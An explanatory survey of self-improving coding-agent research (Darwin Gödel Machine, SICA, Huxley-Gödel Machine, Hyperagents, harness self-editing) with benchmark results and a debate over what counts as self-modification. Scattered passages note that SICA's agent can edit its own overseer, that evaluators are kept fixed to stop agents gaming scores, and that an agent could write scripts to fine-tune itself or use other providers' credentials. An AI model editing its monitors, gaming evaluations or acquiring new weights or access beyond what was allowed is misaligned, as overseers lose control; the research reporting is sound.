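The best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model, so the search roughly matched human engineers despite starting from a deliberately poor agent.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was probably larger on the 50 tasks because picking the highest of many noisy scores favoured an agent that was partly lucky on those tasks or suited to them. The tasks weren't easier in general, since the starting agent did about equally well on both sets. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may also be a little high, because it too comes from tasks that guided the search.

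Six edits separate the starting agent from the best SWE-bench agent. In order, they made the agent:

1. try again, up to three times in all, if its patch is empty or changes only test files;
2. view a chosen range of lines in a file;
3. replace one exact passage, with an error if the passage is missing or appears more than once, where it previously had to overwrite the whole file;
4. summarise older messages and carry on when the conversation gets too long for the model;
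5. write up to three candidate patches, run the project's existing tests on each and select the best, with a model as judge;
6. show the model its earlier candidates and their test results before it writes another, and consult the judge only to break ties.

These are sensible engineering changes that a programmer could have made. Several of them also improve accuracy by using more computation, since an agent that writes three patches makes far more model calls than one that writes only one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The published scores don't separate the benefit of the new code from the benefit of the extra attempts.

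Three of the six edits changed `forward()`, the function that directs the agent's work on a task. Zhang and colleagues had pointed o1 towards this function by describing it in their prompt as the agent's central entry point.

### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions, known as ablations, to see which parts of the system mattered. Each row gives the score of the best agent found:

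| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version that kept only the latest agent gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Like STOP and Gödel Agent, it had no earlier agents to return to after a bad edit. A greedy version that always built on the best agent so far avoided most of that damage, but scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. That gap is the evidence for sometimes building on an agent other than the best.

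The third row bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. In that run, the archive worked as usual, but the starting agent wrote every edit, so the skill of the editor never improved. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 30, which suggests that about a third of its improvement depended on better agents doing the editing. The chain behind that third is only six edits long, too short to show whether the gains would keep building on each other over a hundred.

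These comparisons have weaknesses. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the runs with a fixed editor or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues also give only one score for each version. However, they repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where testing is much cheaper, and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary by similar amounts, the gaps of 8 points or more on Polyglot are unlikely to be due to chance.

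Two of the reduced versions imitate other systems. The version with a fixed editor follows Meta Agent Search, the earlier rival to Gödel Agent. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) presented that system, in which an unchanging "meta agent" draws on an archive of earlier designs. The greedy version follows SICA, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). In SICA, the best agent so far always writes the next version.

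SICA's definition of "best" gives half the weight to the benchmark score, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The final figure is uncertain because scores varied widely, with 44%, 27% and 53% in three consecutive iterations. Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning model inside SICA already did well by itself. SICA's starting code also includes an overseer, a second model that by default checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can cancel its run. The agent can edit the overseer along with the rest of its code.

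### Other models and other tasks

An edit might help only because it suits the quirks of one model or benchmark. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested the evolved agents with models and tasks that the search hadn't used:

| Search used | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
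| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench came within two points of the agent evolved on Polyglot when tested on Polyglot, which is good evidence that its finer editing and repeated attempts help with programming in general. A search restricted to Polyglot's Python tasks also produced an agent that did well in the other languages.

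The edits from the Polyglot run carried over poorly to other models. Zhang and colleagues take the last two rows as further evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of just over one point is weak evidence of that. Switching the starting agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised its Polyglot score slightly more than the whole search did, to 32.0% compared with 30.7% for the fully evolved agent with o3-mini.

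### Does a better coder make a better self-modifier?

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their coding scores and relies on agents that code well also being good at improving themselves. Sakana AI's summary presents this link as a finding, while the paper calls it a key assumption. The assumption is reasonable because editing one's own repository is a coding task, but deciding how to restructure an agent takes somewhat different skills from fixing a known bug in Django.

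*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption by looking at each agent's descendants. It borrows the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants, and defines clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent in a clade. An agent with a modest score can have a high CMP if one of its descendants is likely to score well.

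Nobody can observe the true CMP during a search, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its three children pass 24 each, while agent B passes 24 and its three children pass 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A almost twice as often as B, because A has the higher score and both have three children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because pooling each agent's results with its children's gives about 51% for B and 42.5% for A.

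Wang and colleagues then measured the correlation between each system's guide and the best score among an agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. To keep the comparison fair, they left the branch with the best descendant out of the pooled estimate. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more test results.

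| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only loosely predicts how well its descendants will do. The pooled estimate predicts this better in every column, although on SWE-bench its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine shrinks from about 0.49 to 0.11 without the weighting.

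CMP is also an imperfect measure of skill at self-modification. It uses the coding scores of an agent's descendants, which inherit most of their code from that agent. The descendants can therefore score well because the agent had a good edit tool rather than because it was good at designing new ones. An agent that the search picks often also has more descendants, and so more chances at a high maximum score.

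The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive statistics measure the editing itself more directly. In the full system, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every edit. Agents selected for coding scores therefore broke their children less often. Still being able to edit code is a minimal test. But together with the 11-point gap in the ablation, the result suggests that the assumption holds on average, even though a coding score is a poor predictor of which agent will make the best parent.

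Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof changes Schmidhuber's setting considerably by counting only the final agent's performance, allowing repeated tests under the same conditions and ignoring the resources used to search for proofs. The theorem makes CMP a sensible target, but the actual system only estimates CMP, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

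The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the estimate to choose which agent to edit, through a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there have been few tests. The machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that fails its first few tasks. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

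Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 task evaluations each and newer, cheaper models. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40%. SICA reached 50.0% before repeated errors stopped its progress, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%. The top two differ by only two tasks, too few to establish which search finds better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 processor-hours against 1,231), though some of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine led by 3.4 points and took about a seventh of the time.

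A longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on a related set, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the tasks the search had used. It solved 40.1% of the remaining tasks, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, running the same model.

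### How the scores look now

SWE-bench Verified is no longer considered a reliable measure of coding ability, so scores on it are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI, which introduced the benchmark in 2024, published an audit in February 2026 showing that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its "SWE-bench Verified" page in September 2026.

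The first flaw makes scores too high and the second makes them too low. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because every version faced the same problems with the same model, though an edit could still have scored higher by suiting the faulty tests. Wang and colleagues, aware of the concerns about training data, also tested their agent on the newer SWE-bench-Live. It solved 27.0% of tasks in the Lite version, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

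Later systems have far exceeded the original scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a result by Liu and others, who scored 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Much of that increase may come from the model, which is much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Most of the successors keep the basic design and change how the search uses its archive. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one successor that combines agents from different branches and another that evolves a reviewer alongside the coder. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents handled the same task, to identify habits worth passing on. People designed all these changes, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't edit the code that chooses parents and maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) begins to relax this limit by letting agents rewrite the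 procedure that generates their own improvements.

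## What the agent can rewrite and what stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can rewrite all of their own code, but not the prompt that tells o1 how to choose each improvement. *Hyperagents* instead makes this choice with code that the agent can edit. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), a model edits the harness it is running on. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one model rewrites both its harness and the strategy for improving that harness.

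The table compares what each design lets the agent change. The improvement procedure diagnoses failures and writes edits. The outer loop picks which agent to edit, sends the edited version for testing, and keeps or discards it. The evaluator produces the score.

| Part | STOP | Gödel Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | *Hyperagents* | Xu | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompts and tools | In the improver only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
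| Control code | In the improver only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement procedure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Outer loop | No | Mostly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Evaluator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Choice of model | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weights | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Gödel Agent has almost no separate outer loop, because the agent decides when to test a change and whether to undo it, within a limit of 30 rounds. In Zhou's system, the model can rewrite the rules for choosing which version to build on and which to keep, but not the program that runs this top level of rewriting.

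### Hyperagents: one program that solves tasks and edits itself

A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits code, including its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine used one coding agent for both jobs, which suits only coding tasks. Getting better at writing poetry, to use an example from *Hyperagents*, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

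The difference comes down to one line of the search:

```python
# Darwin Gödel Machine
child = parent.modify(parent, diagnose(parent))

# Hyperagents
child = parent.modify(parent, archive)

# Hyperagents with a fixed editor, for comparison
child = first_agent.modify(parent, archive)
```

In the first version, o1 performs the `diagnose` step. In the second version, which omits this step, the parent's meta agent receives the location of its own code, the results of earlier agents and the number of rounds left, along with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. How it interprets and responds to the results depends on code that it can rewrite for its children.

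The editable program excludes the evaluator, the tasks, the model, the number of rounds and the time limit per round. It also excludes the rule for choosing parents, except in a side experiment with preliminary results. *Hyperagents* gives three reasons for these exclusions: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable.

On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine made similar gains using a diagnosis prompt written specifically for coding.

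The next experiment covered two other kinds of task in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes a reward function that then trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk, and the final test asked for reward functions that would get its torso as high as possible. The table gives medians of five runs on the test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

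| Version | Paper review, % correct | Reward design score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71 (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed editor | 0 (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 (0–56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0 (0–51) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59 (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
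| Existing solution written by people | 63 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. The starting agent scores zero because its replies aren't in the format the scorer accepts, and the model might still judge papers well. Accuracy figures in one hyperagent's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half the papers, so random guesses in the right format would score about 50%. A median of zero means at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that got nothing right, most likely because its replies were still in the wrong format.

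The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison. The hyperagents scored higher on both tasks without anyone rewriting the diagnosis prompt for each domain, but neither difference was statistically significant. In reward design, the hyperagents almost always found reward functions that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted version often found ones that only made it stand tall.

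### Did the editing improve?

To test the meta agents separately, *Hyperagents* moved agents from these runs to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent stayed fixed this time. It had 50 rounds to produce a better task agent, and the measure was the gain in accuracy over the task agent it started with:

| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain, in points |
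|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (0–13) |
| Task agent only | 10 (0–56) |
| Meta agent only | 62 (55–66) |
| Both | 63 (54–63) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The starting score was again zero because of the output format, so some of the 62 points come from the editor noticing and fixing a formatting problem. That is still a general editing skill, and agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine runs gained nothing on the same test. This test is better evidence of improved self-editing than the STOP or Gödel Agent experiments because it holds the task agent constant and varies only the editor.

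Some of the meta agents' additions are visible in their code. One agent wrote a tracker that compares the average of the last five scores with that of the previous five. Another kept notes between rounds. It noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine them. It later noted that an overcorrection had produced a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers.

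The head start mattered less in a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 64% on the grading task and fresh ones reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The transferred agents had already reached 63% after 50 rounds with a fixed editor. *Hyperagents* therefore claims that the editing procedure improved in useful ways, but doesn't claim self-accelerating progress.

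### Editing the harness while running on it

Xu gave each of four models a 49-line harness with a short system prompt, one bash tool and a loop. The harness didn't limit a command's output length or running time. In each of five rounds, each model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. Then, still running on that harness, it read the complete logs and edited the harness's source code. If it added code to shorten long outputs, that code also applied when it read the next round's logs.

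The model can edit every part of the running agent except a fixed execution interface, which calls the model, runs the commands and records everything. A new version replaces the old one without a comparison of their scores, as long as it changes only the harness, completes a trial run and stays within a limit on added lines. That limit falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last.

The results on tasks kept out of the search depended heavily on the model:

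| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Commercial harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% (Codex) |

The two stronger models roughly matched products built by engineers. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness much worse.

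Luna added a routine that deletes old messages when the conversation gets long. Its runs then took longer because the deleted messages contained information the model needed. When Luna read the logs, it mistook the long runs for pointless repetition and cut the history further over the next three rounds, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. On tasks that involve talking to a user, the routine also deleted the user's requests. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Each version took effect because it ran without crashing.

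GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came almost entirely from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. The effect was largest on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that Xu hadn't used in the five rounds. A single broad search there could print more text than the model can take in, which ended the run. Shortening the output raised the score from 34% to 90%. The average on four other new benchmarks rose by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain, by contrast, came from tasks it had finished before but got wrong, so its edits did more than prevent crashes.

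### When another model writes the edits

Many systems described as self-improving don't rewrite themselves in the sense used here, because a different model writes the changes. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) classifies recent systems by who writes the edits, and 13 of its 16 entries rely on an external coding model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run is a borderline case because Claude wrote the edits and o3-mini attempted the benchmark tasks, but both ran in the same scaffold.

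Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment also used an outside editor. Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the tasks, and a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote nearly all the edits. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model can improve its own harness, but it does compare different kinds of edit, all starting from the same 142-line harness in four files.

The search used 20 bug reports from the Python project SymPy, and the final test used 20 more from SymPy and 20 from Django. In one condition, the editor could only write rules for the prompt. In another, it rewrote all four files at once with no restrictions. In a third, it changed one file at a time, and each edit had to pass tests on separate tasks and stay under a limit on the tokens (short pieces of text) processed per task. Shah and Kathrotia then ran most of the finished harnesses with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without further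 changes.

| Harness | Solved with Flash, of 40 | Tokens per task with Flash | Solved with Argon, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 115,000 | 4 |
| Starting harness, best of three tries | 2 | 238,000 | – |
| Prompt rules only | 1 | 61,000 | 6 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 | 452,000 | 12 |
| One file at a time | 16 | 47,000 | 15 |

Prompt rules didn't help Flash. The first rule was never to finish with an empty or untested change, but the share of Django runs that ended that way rose from 15% to 30%. In the harness built one file at a time, code blocked runs from ending that way, and the share fell to zero.

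The unrestricted rewrite and the file-by-file edits did about equally well with Flash. But the rewrite used nearly ten times as many tokens, because it raised the step limit from 12 to 28 without shortening the growing conversation. It also did worse with Argon, although a gap of three tasks out of 40 is too small to prove much. The comparison isn't quite even, because the file-by-file search tested its edits with 100 task runs and the unrestricted one with 24.

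Shah and Kathrotia also report that, in earlier work on a system called ModularRSI (2026), editing every part of a harness at once led to worse results on unseen tasks than leaving the starting version unchanged.

### The ceiling set by fixed weights

A scaffold can stop a model from wasting its abilities, but it seems plausible that with fixed weights there is a limit to what any scaffold can achieve. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, turn this idea into an explicit argument. For a model with weights W, let

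V\*(W) = the best score of W in any scaffold that the model can construct

No sequence of scaffold edits can then take the agent above V\*(W); going higher would require different weights. If the agent starts at 50% and V\*(W) is 80%, future improvements can total at most 30 points, so if the agent keeps improving, its gains must eventually get smaller and smaller.

The argument doesn't predict when the gains will shrink. After a year of tiny improvements, one edit might provide 28 of the 30 points. Shortening outputs on BrowseComp-Plus produced such a jump with the weights unchanged. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour on the way to it.

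They assume that V\*(W) exists. A score that can't exceed 100% always has some upper limit, so the question is whether the weights determine that limit. If a scaffold could be any program, the weights would hardly matter, because the program could solve the task without calling the model, as Gödel Agent's did in the Game of 24.

The ceiling depends on the weights only because the model has to build the scaffold itself, and what it can build also depends on its time, its tools and what it has learned so far. In the reward-design runs, the hyperagents built up a list of valid variable names and other facts about the simulator. The starting agent often used invalid names and could not have written that list at the start. A fixed model that accumulates notes can build scaffolds it couldn't build before, so a test of what it can build today doesn't determine V\*(W).

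Running several copies of a model doesn't remove the ceiling. On a single task, picking the best of several agents' answers can't beat the best answer one of them could reach alone. Across a set of tasks, voting can beat any single agent if the agents fail on different tasks. For example, if three agents each fail a different one of three tasks, each scores 67%, but a majority vote gets all three right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents built from two Claude models on 55 bug reports and found that the agents mostly failed on the same ones. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the 55.

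### Evidence that the gains level off

Nobody has measured V\*(W) for a real model, but Zhou's results are consistent with a limit that depends on the model. He used DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview both to play text-based games, with step-by-step reasoning off, and to rewrite the harness, with reasoning on. Progress rose by 39 percentage points on BabyAI and 33 on Crafter, two of the moderately difficult games. On the hardest, based on the dungeon game NetHack, rewriting the harness didn't help. This could be because the model wasn't capable enough or because the scores were too uninformative to guide the edits, and Zhou names both as limits.

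The near tie between Xu's evolved harnesses and the commercial ones is another hint that they may all be near the limit of what the model can do. Three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol ended between 60.2% and 61.0%, about a point above Codex. The scores may also be similar because the harnesses use the same well-known techniques, and five rounds is a short search.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models revise their own bug fixes over four rounds. For the stronger model, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell with each revision, from 15.6 percentage points to 6.8 and then 2.9. The scaffold didn't change, so this is at most evidence that repeated revision levels off within one scaffold. The gains may also have fallen because the bugs left for later rounds were harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also shrank from one commit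 to the next, but it did the same in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools.

In the comparison that *Dalek* cites, automatic harness rewriting had no consistent advantage over using more computation on each task. Shah and Kathrotia's experiment did find an advantage. Three tries with the starting harness solved no more tasks than one try, while the rewritten harnesses solved at least eight times as many.

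The starting points probably explain much of this disagreement. Another attempt helps when the first one failed by bad luck, but much less when the scaffold has a fault that spoils every attempt, such as feeding the model more text than it can handle. A crude 142-line harness has many such faults. Once someone has fixed them, further edits help less and extra attempts become competitive with them.

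Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they haven't run. The test would compare four scaffolds on the same tasks with the same model: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each would get many attempts per task. If the richer scaffolds solved tasks that the simpler ones never solved, scaffold changes would be expanding what the agent can solve, not just helping it solve the same tasks sooner.

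### When a scaffold can bring in other weights

The ceiling applies to one set of weights, but a scaffold edit can sometimes change which weights the agent uses. The clearest case is Gödel Agent, which called GPT-4o and so was no longer bound by GPT-3.5's limit. An agent that can reach several models is limited by what it can build from all of them together, and that limit changes whenever a provider releases a new model.

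The agents in *Hyperagents* and in Xu's system were designed without that option. *Hyperagents* kept the model outside the editable code and ran the agents in containers without general internet access. In Xu's system, the execution interface makes the model calls. The limit on these agents therefore depends on network access and credentials as well as on the weights. The same code with a working key for another provider's model would have a different limit.

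Training is the other exception. A fine-tuning service takes examples and returns a model with adjusted weights. An agent with access to one could add a few lines to its scaffold that collect its successful runs, submit them for training and switch to the resulting model. Each line is an ordinary code edit, but the resulting agent has new weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treat training during use as a separate case from scaffold rewriting because it can raise the ceiling itself.

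Training can change how an agent behaves even when the main model's weights stay frozen. Turbo Harness, one of the systems Shah and Kathrotia describe, does this by training a small separate model to choose a harness change for each task. People set up the training in that system, but an agent with enough computing power and permission to run its own programs could write such a training script as part of its scaffold.

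## Whether rewriting the scaffold is self-modification

Most researchers who build these systems call scaffold rewriting self-modification. Zhou uses the term for the changes his frozen model makes to its harness, and Wang and colleagues say that coding agents grow a tree of self-modifications as they edit their own codebases. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) applies the term even though its model only drafts, tests and commits new versions of its own system prompt.

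Other writers use different definitions. Zelikman and colleagues don't consider STOP full recursive self-improvement because its language model stayed the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, memory and skills, weights, and scaffolding code as four layers that a system might modify, and treats the scaffolding code, not the weights, as the most fundamental. Computer scientists also use the term "self-modifying code" in an older, narrower sense, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as programs that alter their own instructions while they run. Gödel Agent fits this definition because it replaces its functions in memory while running, but the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't because its edits take effect only when a new program starts.

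The case for the broad usage has three premises:

1. The thing that acts, and that people oversee, is the model together with its scaffold.
2. An edit to the scaffold changes how that whole behaves.
3. An agent that changes its own later behaviour in a lasting way modifies itself.

If these premises hold, a model that rewrites its scaffold is part of an agent that modifies itself, even if no weights change. Each premise faces a serious objection, and so does the conclusion.

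### Whether the agent is more than its weights

When the example agent corrected `dates.py`, the model wrote a tool call and the scaffold ran it on a particular machine, with a particular account's permissions. People oversee that whole combination by reading its logs, restricting its account and controlling its off switch. Published definitions of an agent also include more than the model. *SIA* (2026), which presents a system that updates both weights and scaffold, defines an agent as a program containing the model, the system prompt and the code around them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) defines it as weights, memory, tools and workflow together.

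The objection to calling this self-modification is that an agent's knowledge and goals lie mostly in its weights. A model that moves to another scaffold can still write Python and refuses most of the same requests. Perhaps a model that gets a better edit tool hasn't modified itself, just as a carpenter hasn't when she buys a better saw.

Someone who holds this view can cite work in which a model changes its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures and rewrote the weights behind them without training, and its accuracy improved on problems it had never seen. Because the improvement needs no new prompt or harness, it moves with the weights, unlike an improvement to `agent.py`. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) similarly groups STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine as systems that act on code,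 separate from work that edits weights.

But equating the agent with its weights makes it hard to count agents. A provider can run one set of weights for thousands of customers at once, so the program fixing a calendar and the program drafting a contract for another company would be the same agent. An overseer who switched off the calendar program would not have stopped that agent. Some of an agent's goals also come from outside the weights. Its prompt usually determines whether it fixes bugs or answers customers' emails, and whether it may access the live database.

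The comparison with a carpenter's saw is also weak, because a model without a scaffold can't go and look for one as a carpenter could look for a saw. The model does nothing until some other program calls it.

A scaffold edit does leave much of the system unchanged, as the objection says. The models in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* began with an empty system prompt, but beneath it were each provider's hidden defaults and safety layers, which the experimenters could neither see nor control. They describe their subject as modification on top of an unknown base. That base is probably a better guide than `agent.py` to what the system knows or how it would answer a harmful request. But an edit can modify a system without changing its most important part, just as removing a car's brakes modifies the car without changing the engine.

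### Whether an edit changes behaviour or only the input

A model with fixed weights is a fixed function, so one could say that a prompt edit only gives it different input. If x is the task, Σ(x) is the text that the scaffold builds from it, and p is the model with weights θ, then the chance of a given reply is

p_θ(reply | Σ(x))

An edit replaces the scaffold Σ with Σ′ and leaves the model p_θ unchanged. On this view, the agent receives different input but responds to input in the same way as before.

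That is true of the model, but the premise concerns the whole agent, and a user who sends the same input before and after the edit may get different results. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a stored skill for each new task, runs it through a frozen model and revises the skill according to the result. The system's policy (how it chooses actions) changes because its memory changes.

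Control code also affects behaviour after the model replies, by determining whether the agent runs a command, tries again or stops. Deleting the example agent's stop check would leave the model's input unchanged, but the agent would continue where it used to stop.

However, some scaffold edits don't change the agent's behaviour. Renaming a variable or adding a comment usually changes nothing, and Liu and Han found that swapping one finished scaffold for another changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same scaffold. The premise should therefore say that scaffold edits can change behaviour, and the argument covers only the edits that do.

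### Whether every note would count

If any lasting change to later behaviour is self-modification, then the agent modified itself when it wrote the time zone note in `memory.md`, because later runs load the note and use it to set the time zone. By this standard, an agent would modify itself whenever it learned a fact, and the term would lose most of its usefulness as a warning.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, offer a way to separate learning from self-modification. In their model, a policy π chooses the next action from the agent's entire history of actions and observations. Each action has two parts:

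a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1})

Here ǎ_t is what the agent does in the world at step t, and π_{t+1} is the policy it will use at the next step. An agent that always selects the policy it already has never modifies itself, however much it learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates of how good each action is, therefore doesn't count as self-modification. Its preferred actions change with experience, but the same function of its history always determines both the updates and the actions.

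By the same reasoning, the time zone note would not count as self-modification. The example scaffold has always followed the rule "load `memory.md` and show it to the model", and the note only adds text to that file, whereas rewriting the loop replaces the rule.

The line depends on how one describes the system. The computer also follows the rule "run whatever is in `agent.py`", and that rule stays the same however the file is edited. Under this description, a rewritten loop is just more history too. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining each action to include a separate choice of policy. They sensibly treat a Gödel machine that rewrites its source code as changing its policy, but an engineer can't use their mathematics to determine which files on a real disk hold the policy.

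Some notes, such as "skip the tests for small fixes", are also rules. Chen and colleagues observe that the same content may be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a persistent memory and critical once the agent turns it into a workflow rule. They therefore distinguish permission to store something from its authority to influence later decisions.

Defenders of the premise can accept that a note which steers later runs is a small self-modification, and add that most small self-modifications are harmless. Or they can limit the premise to changes in the agent's rules. The time zone note then doesn't count as self-modification, but someone has to judge each doubtful note. Rewriting the loop counts as self-modification under both versions, so the conclusion about scaffold code doesn't depend on the choice.

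### Whether a child is the same agent

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent edits a copy of its repository and stays in the archive unchanged. One could say that it has built a second, similar agent rather than modified itself.

This is a good description of what happens during the search, when parent and child both exist and either may become a parent again. But whether the parent survives depends on whether somebody keeps a copy. Gödel Agent overwrites itself in memory. If someone had saved the old version before each edit, the agent would have run the same way, and it would be odd if the backup meant that the agent had created a successor instead of modifying itself. Programmers who use version control keep every old version of a program and still say they changed it.

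Researchers also mix the two descriptions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, a model that commits a new version of its own prompt writes a handover message to its "successor". The objection also applies to weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, each session starts from the original weights, and the edit it submits replaces the model then in use. The model that writes an edit can therefore be a different version from the model that the edit replaces.

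Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that there is no answer to "same agent?" until someone says what has to stay fixed. Write U for an update and Π for a test that picks out the states with some chosen property. The property survives the update if

UΠ = ΠU

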